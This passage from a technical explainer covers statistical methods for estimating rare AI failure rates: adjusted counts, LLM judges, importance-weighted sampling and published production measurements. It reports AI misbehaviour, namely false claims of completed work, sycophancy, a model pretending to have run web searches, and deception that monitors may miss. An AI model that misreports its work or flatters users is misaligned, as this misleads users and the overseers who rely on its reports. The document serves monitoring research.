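*Expectation-maximization* comes from the 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues that gave the prior-shift adjustment for several classes. The developer starts with a guess at the prevalence, adjusts every prediction to that guess, and uses the average adjusted prediction over the traffic as the next guess. Suppose the detector gives only two probabilities, 98.9% for flagged conversations and 9.2% for the rest, both calibrated on the enriched set. If the developer starts from 50%, the first four updates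 give 10.2%, 2.1%, 0.93% and 0.59%. The tenth gives 0.21%, and later ones slowly approach 0.1%. If the developer stops when an update changes the guess by less than 0.01 percentage points, the final estimate is 0.16%.

The predictions have to be calibrated, as with any use of that adjustment. If every probability were exactly 0 or 1, the method would return the raw flag rate of 1.09%.

*Black-box shift estimation*, which Zachary Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs only the detector's decisions. It solves for the importance weight of each class. In the enriched set, 45% of conversations are flagged failures, 0.5% are flagged non-failures, 5% are unflagged failures and 49.5% are unflagged non-failures. Weighting these shares should reproduce the flagged and unflagged shares of deployment traffic:

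0.45 × w(failure) + 0.005 × w(non-failure) = 0.01089

0.05 × w(failure) + 0.495 × w(non-failure) = 0.98911

Solving the equations gives weights of 0.002 for failures and 1.998 for non-failures, the same as in the first section. Half of the enriched set are failures, so the prevalence is 0.5 × 0.002, or 0.1%. With two classes, this method is equivalent to the adjusted count and has the same weakness. With several kinds of failure, there is one equation per class, and the solution becomes unstable if the detector often confuses two of the kinds.

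Another approach is to match the distribution of scores. The developer separately bins the scores of labelled failures, labelled non-failures and traffic, then looks for the mixture of the first two histograms that comes closest to the third. Schumacher and colleagues tested a version called DyS with ten bins. The extra detail can help a lot when failures are rare. Suppose the top bin holds 60% of failures and 0.01% of non-failures. Raising the failure rate from zero to 0.1% would increase that bin's share of traffic from 0.01% to 0.07%, while the overall flag rate would rise only from 1.00% to 1.09%. But the developer still has to measure the 0.01%, which takes far more than 1,000 labelled non-failures.

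*Median Sweep* computes an adjusted count at many thresholds, discards those where sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate by less than a quarter, and takes the median of the rest. Kloos and colleagues modified it to make *Continuous Sweep*, which fits a smooth curve, such as a normal distribution, to the scores of each class. It then averages the adjusted counts over a continuous range of thresholds from t₁ to t₂:

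estimate = 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ [p(t) − f(t)] / [s(t) − f(t)] dt.

Continuous Sweep also replaces the fixed cut-off of a quarter with one that minimises the variance. In the paper's simulations, it did better than Median Sweep and about as well as DyS and expectation-maximization.

Kloos and colleagues prove that Continuous Sweep is unbiased and derive its variance, but in both cases they assume the two score distributions are known. For rare failures, errors in those distributions are the main problem. If a fitted normal curve puts 0.13% of non-failures above some threshold and the true share is 0.3%, a detector with 90% sensitivity at that threshold would overestimate the failure rate by about 0.2 percentage points, twice the true value.

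### What the benchmarks cover

Schumacher and colleagues compared 24 methods on 40 datasets in more than five million runs. With two classes, simply counting a classifier's predictions gave an average error of 26 percentage points. The adjusted count at the default threshold reduced this to 14, expectation-maximization to 7, and DyS and Median Sweep to between 5 and 6. Tuning the underlying classifier made little difference. With three or more classes, all methods did worse, and expectation-maximization was among the best after tuning.

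In a 2022 competition called LeQua, according to Kloos and colleagues, DyS and expectation-maximization did particularly well. Nobody had entered Median Sweep.

These results are a poor guide to failures at one in 1,000. Apart from test sets with no positives at all, Schumacher and colleagues tested no prevalence below 1%. Even on their largest dataset, with about 130,000 records, Median Sweep's average error was 0.3 percentage points, three times the failure rate in the running example. Absolute error is also a misleading measure here. A method that always estimated zero would be off by only 0.1 percentage points on the running example and look far better than any method in the benchmark.

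### Language-model judges and labelled sets with the wrong failure rate

When the detector is a language model, researchers call it a *judge*. The judge labels every answer, and people label a smaller set to measure the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of combining the two sets of labels when the failure rate in the human-labelled set differs from the rate in the traffic.

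One of them is *prediction-powered inference*, a popular method from 2023. It takes the judge's flag rate on all the traffic and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled set. The table lists what each method assumes is the same in the labelled set and in deployment. The last column applies each method to the running example, using the enriched set as the labelled set.

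| Method | What has to hold | Estimate (truth: 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the judge's flags | Misses and false alarms cancel out | 1.09% |
| Use the failure rate of the labelled set | Same failure rate | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Same average difference between label and verdict | 5.6% |
| Apply the failure rates of flagged and unflagged cases | Same failure rates given the verdict | 10.2% |
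| Adjusted count | Same sensitivity and false positive rate | 0.1% |

Half the conversations in the enriched set are failures, but the judge flags only 45.5% because its missed failures outnumber its false alarms. Prediction-powered inference therefore adds 4.5 percentage points to the deployment flag rate of 1.09%. This correction goes in the wrong direction, because the judge flags too many conversations in deployment. Weighting the labelled conversations would fix this, but the weights depend on the deployment prevalence, which the developer is trying to estimate. Recorded selection probabilities would allow weighting without knowing the prevalence.

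Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate. They held positives at 50% of the test data and varied their share of the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Only the adjusted count stayed unbiased across that range. They did not simulate rare classes, where the adjusted count's variance is the larger problem.

They also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates:

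π + d ± z √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f).

Here n is the number of judged conversations, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled non-failures and failures, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, the formula adds one flagged and one unflagged case to each labelled class and z²/2 of each to the traffic before calculating the rates, and increases n, m₀ and m₁ to match. It also moves the centre slightly, by

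d = 2z² [ π s(1 − s)/m₁ − (1 − π) f(1 − f)/m₀ ].

Limits below 0 or above 1 become 0 or 1.

In the running example, the interval is 0 to 0.71%. With 100,000 labelled non-failures, it would narrow to between 0.03% and 0.17%. Counting the failures in 100,000 random conversations would give an even narrower interval, about 0.08% to 0.12%.

The middle term under the square root, which comes from the false positive rate, dominates when failures are rare. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a labelling budget between the classes, which here gives about 29 non-failures for every failure. Their rule assumes that the flag rate is close to the true rate. Minimising the variance directly gives about 330 to one. Both ratios put nearly all the labels on non-failures, so an enriched set with equal numbers of each class suits this purpose badly.

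Intervals can be wide even when the behavior is common. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used adjusted counts to estimate how often language models endorse authoritarian statements, and resampled the judges' labelled examples so that the intervals would account for the judges' errors. For EuroLLM's answers, the estimate was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

### Is the judge worth using?

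If people are going to label some answers anyway, they could label a random sample and estimate the failure rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the judge's estimate gives a lower variance than this with the same number of human labels, assuming the judge can be run on unlimited traffic. A judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be right at least 85.4% of the time when half the cases are positive, and 99.9% of the time when the prevalence is 0.1%. At that lower prevalence, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate below about 0.07%.

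Seven judges were tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to beat human-only labelling, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge beats human-only labelling depends on the task as well as the judge.

The correction can also make comparisons between models less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their estimated win rates, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. Correcting Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts raised the share of trials with the right ranking from 0% to 37%, but correcting GPT-4.1's lowered it from 86% to 46%. GPT-4.1's uncorrected verdicts already ranked the models well, and the correction mostly added noise. With labels for 40% of the comparisons, correcting GPT-4.1's verdicts raised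 the share from 61% to 75%.

Correcting several categories at once adds more noise. In a simulation of 1,000 items with six possible grades, correction reduced the judge's bias towards the middle grades, but it made the standard errors two to five times as large.

### When the labelled sample is random

The adjusted count's advantage disappears if the labelled set is a random sample of the traffic. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference then has a lower variance in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. A tuned version does better still:

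estimate = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the traffic − flag rate in the labelled sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When there is far more traffic than labelled data, the best λ is the failure rate among flagged cases minus the failure rate among unflagged ones. In the running example, this difference is about 0.08, so the judge should have very little influence on the estimate.

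The table applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to two detectors with 90% sensitivity at 0.1% prevalence. Each figure is relative to counting failures in the labelled sample without using the detector.

| Method | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the detector | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted count | 12.6 | 0.23 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.0 | 0.20 |
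| Tuned version | 0.93 | 0.19 |

With the first detector, two of the methods are at least ten times worse than doing nothing, and the tuned version saves only 7% of the labels. With the second detector, every method saves more than three-quarters of the labels. Reducing false alarms therefore matters far more than the choice between prediction-powered methods and adjusted counts.

Chen and colleagues tested prevalences only from 10% to 90%, but they found large differences between the methods even in that range. They used real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with human labels for about 40 to 50 comparisons per pair. The adjusted count's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them nearly useless. The tuned method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, and their coverage was close to the intended 90%.

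*Maximum likelihood* also uses both sources. It finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that together make all the human labels and verdicts most probable. Chen and colleagues show that it is as efficient as the tuned method when the labelled sample is random and the verdicts are yes-or-no. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) improve it by restricting sensitivity and the false positive rate to 75% credible intervals based on the labelled data. These intervals are wide when there are few labels and narrow as more arrive. The restriction adds a small bias but reduces variance.

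On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe answers, the restriction reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. Shen and colleagues also show that an error in the false positive rate matters (1 − π)/π times as much as an error in the sensitivity, or 999 times as much in the running example.

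Their method also assumes a random labelled sample. The formula uses the share of failures among the labelled cases as evidence about the failure rate, so an enriched set would pull the estimate towards 50%. The developer could drop that part of the formula and use the labelled cases only to learn the error rates. If the restrictions were also removed, the estimate would equal the adjusted count, as long as that count fell between 0 and 1.

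### A judge that flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate meant to catch bad conversations flagged none in one batch of 100, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as items in the cart that the customer had not ordered.

When a detector flags nothing, the adjusted count is −f/(s − f), which is zero or negative whatever the true failure rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing cannot put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is right for their gate, which had no known ability to catch this sort of defect, so its result was consistent with any failure rate. A detector with known sensitivity can provide a limit. If one with 90% sensitivity flagged none of 100 random conversations, the failure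 rate would probably be below about 3%.

The cause was mostly that the gate responded only to crashes and fixed checks, not to the language-model judge that scored the same conversations. That judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations in a larger set. A developer could use those notes as the detector instead, after measuring how often they are right.

### Are the detector's errors the same in deployment?

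The adjusted count depends on the detector having the same sensitivity and false positive rate in live traffic as in the labelled set. A change in the false positive rate shifts the estimate by a fixed amount. If the rate is 1.0% among the labelled non-failures but 1.1% in deployment, the running example's estimate rises from 0.10% to 0.21%. A change in sensitivity alters the estimate roughly in proportion. If a third of deployed failures are of a kind missing from the labelled set, and the detector scores them like ordinary conversations, the real sensitivity is about 60% and the estimate falls to 0.067%.

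Some evidence suggests that judges' error rates do vary. When Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with human votes, it agreed with 74% of votes against Claude when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 44% when the opponent was Qwen3-235B. Each pair had fewer than 50 labelled comparisons, so part of the difference may be due to chance. In the ordering-agent study, Zhang and colleagues deliberately oversampled conversations with the kinds of defect that the gate was worst at catching. They expect the gate to catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic, so a correction based on their sample would be too large for that traffic.

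If the errors depend on something the developer has recorded, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and then combining the results. In the running example, suppose the detector flags 15% of the non-failures among long tasks, as in the previous section, and 16.2% of all long tasks. The adjusted count for that group is (0.162 − 0.15)/(0.9 − 0.15), which gives the correct rate of 1.6%. If half the non-failures in the labelled set were long tasks, the estimated overall false positive rate would be 7.6%, and a single correction would give a negative failure rate.

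Comparing estimates at different thresholds can reveal some mismatches between the labelled cases and the traffic without new labels. Kloos and colleagues show that the adjusted count has the same expected value at every threshold if the score distributions are correct, so estimates that differ by more than chance would explain are a sign of a mismatch. But the estimates can agree and still be wrong. For example, if the true failure rate is 0.1% and a third of failures always score like ordinary conversations, the estimate will be about 0.067% at every threshold.

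With a small budget, it is better to label some of the flagged conversations from live traffic. A random sample of 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations should contain about 83 failures, a precision of 8.3%. Multiplying the flag rate by the precision and dividing by the sensitivity gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0109 × 0.083 / 0.9, or 0.1%. Its standard error is about 0.01 percentage points, compared with 0.35 when the same number of non-failures were labelled. This calculation does not use the false positive rate, but it still relies on the sensitivity measured on collected failures. Checking that sensitivity requires labelling unflagged conversations, as in the correction for verification bias.

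## Live systems: estimating failure rates from weighted samples

A developer who labels random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and records every conversation's chance of selection, can estimate the failure rate without assuming anything about the detector's errors. But each failure found in unflagged traffic represents a huge number of conversations, so the estimate can depend on one or two labels.

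### Undoing unequal selection

Suppose the developer labels 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and 1,000 of the 989,110 unflagged ones. A flagged conversation then has a 1 in 10.89 chance of selection, and an unflagged one has a chance of about 1 in 989. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, from 1952, divides each labelled case by its chance of selection:

estimated number of failures = Σ yᵢ / cᵢ.

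Here yᵢ is 1 if conversation i is a failure and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the probability that the developer samples conversation i. A failure adds 1/cᵢ to the total if it is sampled and 0 otherwise, so on average it adds 1.

The older *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator*, from 1943, suits samples drawn one case at a time, where the same case can come up twice. If each of m draws picks conversation i with probability qᵢ, then

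estimated number of failures = (1/m) Σ yᵢ / qᵢ,

with one term for every draw. When the sample is a small part of the traffic, cᵢ is close to m × qᵢ and the two estimators nearly agree.

As before, the flagged sample should contain about 83 failures, which represent 900. The unflagged sample should contain 0.1 failures, so the result depends on whether one turns up:

| Failures in the unflagged sample | Chance | Typical estimate (truth: 0.10%) |
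|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.29% |

A single failure counts as 989 and adds about 0.1 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, as much as the true rate itself. Even so, the design's standard error is 0.033 points, compared with 0.071 for 2,000 conversations drawn at random. Matching it with a random sample would take about 9,300 labels.

When a sample contains no unflagged failures, as nine in ten do, the result needs careful reporting. The usual formula would give the unflagged group a standard error of zero. But as with false alarms, finding none in 1,000 cases is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, which here would mean almost 3,000 missed failures and an overall rate of 0.39%.

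### How strongly to favour risky cases

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the sampling probabilities that minimise the variance of estimates for a wide range of measures. For a failure rate, their formula makes each case's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its risk of failure. Flagged conversations fail about 820 times as often as unflagged ones, so the developer should sample them at about 29 times the rate. With 2,000 labels, that means about 480 flagged conversations and 1,520 unflagged ones, even though each unflagged one is almost certainly fine. The standard error is then 0.029 points.

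Labelling too few unflagged conversations is dangerous. If the developer labelled 1,990 flagged conversations and only 10 unflagged ones, each unflagged conversation would represent 98,911. About 999 in 1,000 such samples would give an estimate near 0.09%, and the other would give about 10%. The estimator would still be unbiased because the rare high estimate offsets the many low ones, but a developer who samples once would almost certainly get a low one.

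A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. Leslie Kish's approximation, from 1965, is

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of case i. The sample with 10 unflagged conversations has an effective size of about 10. The equal split has one of 1,022, although it estimates the failure rate as precisely as 9,300 random labels. The approximation uses only the weights, so it gives no credit for finding more failures. It is better at detecting a few dominant weights than at predicting the width of an interval.

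*Clipping* reduces the standard error by capping the weights. With a cap of 100 and the equal split, the standard error falls from 0.033 to about 0.010 percentage points, while the average estimate falls from 0.100% to 0.091%. The total error is smaller, but the cap shrinks only the contribution of failures that the detector missed. If the detector missed 1,000 failures instead of 100, the true rate would be 0.19% and the clipped estimate would average 0.10%. Raising the weights to a power below 1 causes a milder version of the same problem.

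It is safer to prevent extreme weights when choosing the sample. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing in some ordinary random sampling, mainly so that the labels can be reused for other measures. If a share δ of the draws is random, no case can have an importance weight above 1/δ. The random draws add no bias, but they use labels on low-risk conversations. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides the data into groups and applies importance weights only within each group, so that badly calibrated scores do less harm.

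### Adapting the sample as labels arrive

The square-root rule requires the risks, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Marchant and Rubinstein use the classifier's scores as a first guess at the risks. They then label a small batch, update the estimated risk in each band of scores, and use the new estimates to choose the next batch. They also set a minimum selection probability so that every relevant case can still be chosen.

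Choosing cases in the light of earlier labels might seem to bias the result. It doesn't, because each label's weight uses the probability in force when that case was drawn. The estimated number of failures is therefore unbiased after any fixed number of labels. Ratios such as sensitivity and precision have a small bias that disappears as labels accumulate. (Stopping as soon as the estimate looks good would bring bias back.)

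These methods help most with measures that depend on the rare class. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes 100 failures, which means labelling about 100,000 random cases in the running example. Marchant and Rubinstein tested their method on seven datasets, in which common cases outnumbered rare ones by up to 3,381 to 1. After 2,000 labels, its error in estimating the F1 score was the lowest or tied for lowest on six of them. On a product-matching dataset, the mean squared error of random sampling was at least ten times that of the methods that favoured informative cases. When the classifier's scores were already accurate, though, adapting the sampling gained little over using the scores once.

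These methods deliberately seek out likely errors, so estimates that leave out the weights tend to be too high. *Active Testing* (2021) confirmed this in an experiment where uncorrected estimates clearly overstated a model's error. It also found that rules for choosing useful training examples can be poor at choosing test cases, because training benefits from cases whose uncertainty more data could resolve, while a test also has to measure errors that no amount of data would prevent.

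*Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) adapts active testing to language models by grouping similar tasks instead of relying on the model's confidence. Its experiments use at most 100 labels, so they are more relevant to ordinary error rates than to failures that occur once in 1,000 cases.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has used weighted sampling daily for more than a year to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) define prevalence as the share of views that went to such content, so an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one.

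Each item gets a sampling weight of

Vᵛ × (sᵞ + ε),

where V is its number of views that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents v and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and both are 1 in production. The small floor ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, and items without a score get a stand-in such as the day's median. A language model then labels the sampled items.

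The estimate divides by each item's draw probability q, as in the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator:

estimated prevalence = Σ (V × y / q) / Σ (V / q).

With both exponents at 1 and a tiny floor, V/q is almost proportional to 1/s, so an item with a score of 0.01 counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. Pinterest uses the score to choose which items to check, and determines separately whether each one is a violation.

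Using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalences confidential, so outsiders can't check those estimates against another source. Dobi and colleagues tested the statistics on a simulated platform instead, with 300,000 items, a violation rate of 0.5% and 10,000 labels per trial.

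| Exponent on the risk score (γ) | Interval width relative to γ = 0 | Effective sample size as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 43% |
| 2 | about 0.46 | 8% |
| 4 | about 1.6 | 1% |

An exponent of 1 narrowed the intervals by about 46%, even though it more than halved the effective sample size. At an exponent of 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations. But a few very large weights dominated each estimate, and the intervals were wider than with no score.

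The best exponent depends on how the score relates to risk. In the simulation, the odds of a violation rise roughly with s to the power 4.5 when scores are low, so the square-root rule gives an exponent a little above 2. If the score were a calibrated probability, the rule would give 0.5. Dobi and colleagues recommend running a pilot, then using the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

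They also simulated a risk score that had become less accurate. Moderate deterioration widened the intervals by 27% and severe deterioration by 63%, while bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. The effective sample size hardly changed, and rose slightly in the severe case, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations found. Even the severe case was fairly mild, because violations still tended to score higher than other content. A new kind of violation with scores near zero would enter the sample very rarely and carry a very large weight when it did.

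*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a second use for the same labels. Pinterest estimates the prevalence of violations in each band of risk scores, then applies those rates to A/B tests. This avoids labelling a new sample for every test, but it could miss a change that makes content more harmful without changing its score.

### When the labels are wrong

Weights correct for selection but not for labelling errors. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about one false detection for every real one. With 90% sensitivity, the measured prevalence would be 0.19%. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

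The same labeller would wrongly mark about one of the developer's 1,000 unflagged conversations as a failure. That error would count as 989 failures and roughly double the estimate.

Pinterest normally reports uncorrected figures. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. If measured prevalence is 0.1%, reviewers would have to check 10,000 non-violations to expect one false positive at that threshold rate. Pinterest draws these cases from the same weighted design, because a labeller may make more mistakes on widely viewed or risky content than on a convenient test set.

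When estimated prevalence rises suddenly, Pinterest labels the same items again and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the increase. This makes sense when most errors are false positives, but checking only positives can't reveal violations that the labeller missed.

Automatic labeling would let the developer use a larger unflagged sample. A language model could label 100,000 unflagged conversations, which should contain about ten failures. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also wrongly label about 100 others as failures. At three minutes each, a person could check all of the roughly 110 conversations labeled as failures in less than six hours. If the model caught every failure, the unflagged group's contribution to the standard error would fall from 0.031 to 0.003 points. If it missed some, the estimate would be too low, and the person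 would not discover this by checking only the conversations it had labeled as failures.

### What AI developers have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures describe users' apparent distress, not failures by the model.

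OpenAI says its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. The post gives neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate, and it does not mention labelling a sample of unflagged messages. The false positive rate matters because a rate of 0.01% could by itself produce the entire reported 0.01% of messages.

Error rates on the post's difficult test conversations do not represent those in production traffic, as in the later GPT-6 Astra system card. The size of an improvement can also differ between the tests and production. On the psychosis and mania tests, undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in production. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 94% on the tests and an estimated 80% in production. For suicide and self-harm, it was 61% on the tests and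 an estimated 65% in production.

Williams and colleagues later measured actual failures by sampling ChatGPT conversations uniformly and having a language model grade the last response in each. They did not filter the conversations first, so no unflagged group went unlabelled. False claims of having completed work appeared in 259 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, and unsafe help with self-harm appeared in 3.7 of every 100,000.

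They published these rates beside results on prompts chosen because they had caused failures before:

| Type of content, GPT-5.4 | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in production | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
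| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts one rate to the other, and in two categories the challenging prompts found no failures although production traffic contained some.

The production rates are based on the grader's verdicts and aren't corrected for its errors. One false positive per 100,000 responses would account for more than a quarter of the self-harm figure. The sample also excludes enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Weighting can't account for those conversations because they had no chance of being selected.

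Uniform sampling also requires very large samples to measure very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For those, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests and other targeted searches.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week of Anthropic's traffic in December 2025. A small model screened out those unlikely to be relevant, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,233. The larger model found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the original sample.

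Screening reduces the harm from false positives here, as it does in the two-stage check on Claude Code's actions. About 1% of the conversations that the larger model rated were severe cases, and a false positive rate of 0.1% at that stage would add only about 110 more. If the larger model had rated all 1.5 million conversations with the same false positive rate, false positives would have added about 1,500.

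But screening can also discard real cases. Sharma and colleagues tested the screener on 5,000 conversations that users had given feedback on, and it dropped 11.7% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. That share may have been different for ordinary traffic, because the screener removed 78% of all the feedback conversations, compared with 93% of the random sample.

Rating a random sample of 10,000 of the 1.39 million screened-out conversations would have tested this directly and increased the total number of ratings by less than a tenth. Each severe case in that sample would have represented 139 conversations and added about 0.009 percentage points to the estimate.

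Some published rates apply only to a particular kind of conversation. Anthropic reported that its assistant Claude was sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter or agree with users, in 9% of conversations seeking guidance and 25% of those about relationships. Comparing either figure with a rate for all traffic requires multiplying it by the share of traffic those conversations make up.

### Failures that neither the score nor the label catches

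Failures with low risk scores are hard to find, but their rate can still be estimated by labeling a large enough random sample of unflagged traffic. A better score would reduce the number of labels needed, but only if these failures share something the score can detect.

Adding more labels doesn't correct for failures that the labeller can't recognise. Suppose the million conversations contained another 500 failures that looked like successes to every labeller. The true rate would be 0.15%, but with more labels the estimate would settle at 0.10% and its interval would keep narrowing around that wrong value.

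Some harmful behaviour could easily be of this kind. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deception often depends on finding a model's intent in its written reasoning, and that future models may reason less openly. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they would miss a user who acted on bad advice and never came back to mention it.

Reviewers can also miss a failure because nobody has defined it yet. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI's list of known failures had no category for this until the behaviour appeared, so no weighted estimate would have included it.

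Finding such failures takes an open-ended search. Williams and colleagues ran an automated search over about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. They calculated that this result would rule out any new type more common than about one in 35,000, if the search reliably detects anything that occurs at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is that a retrospective search of the same kind found the calculator behaviour, which was relatively common.
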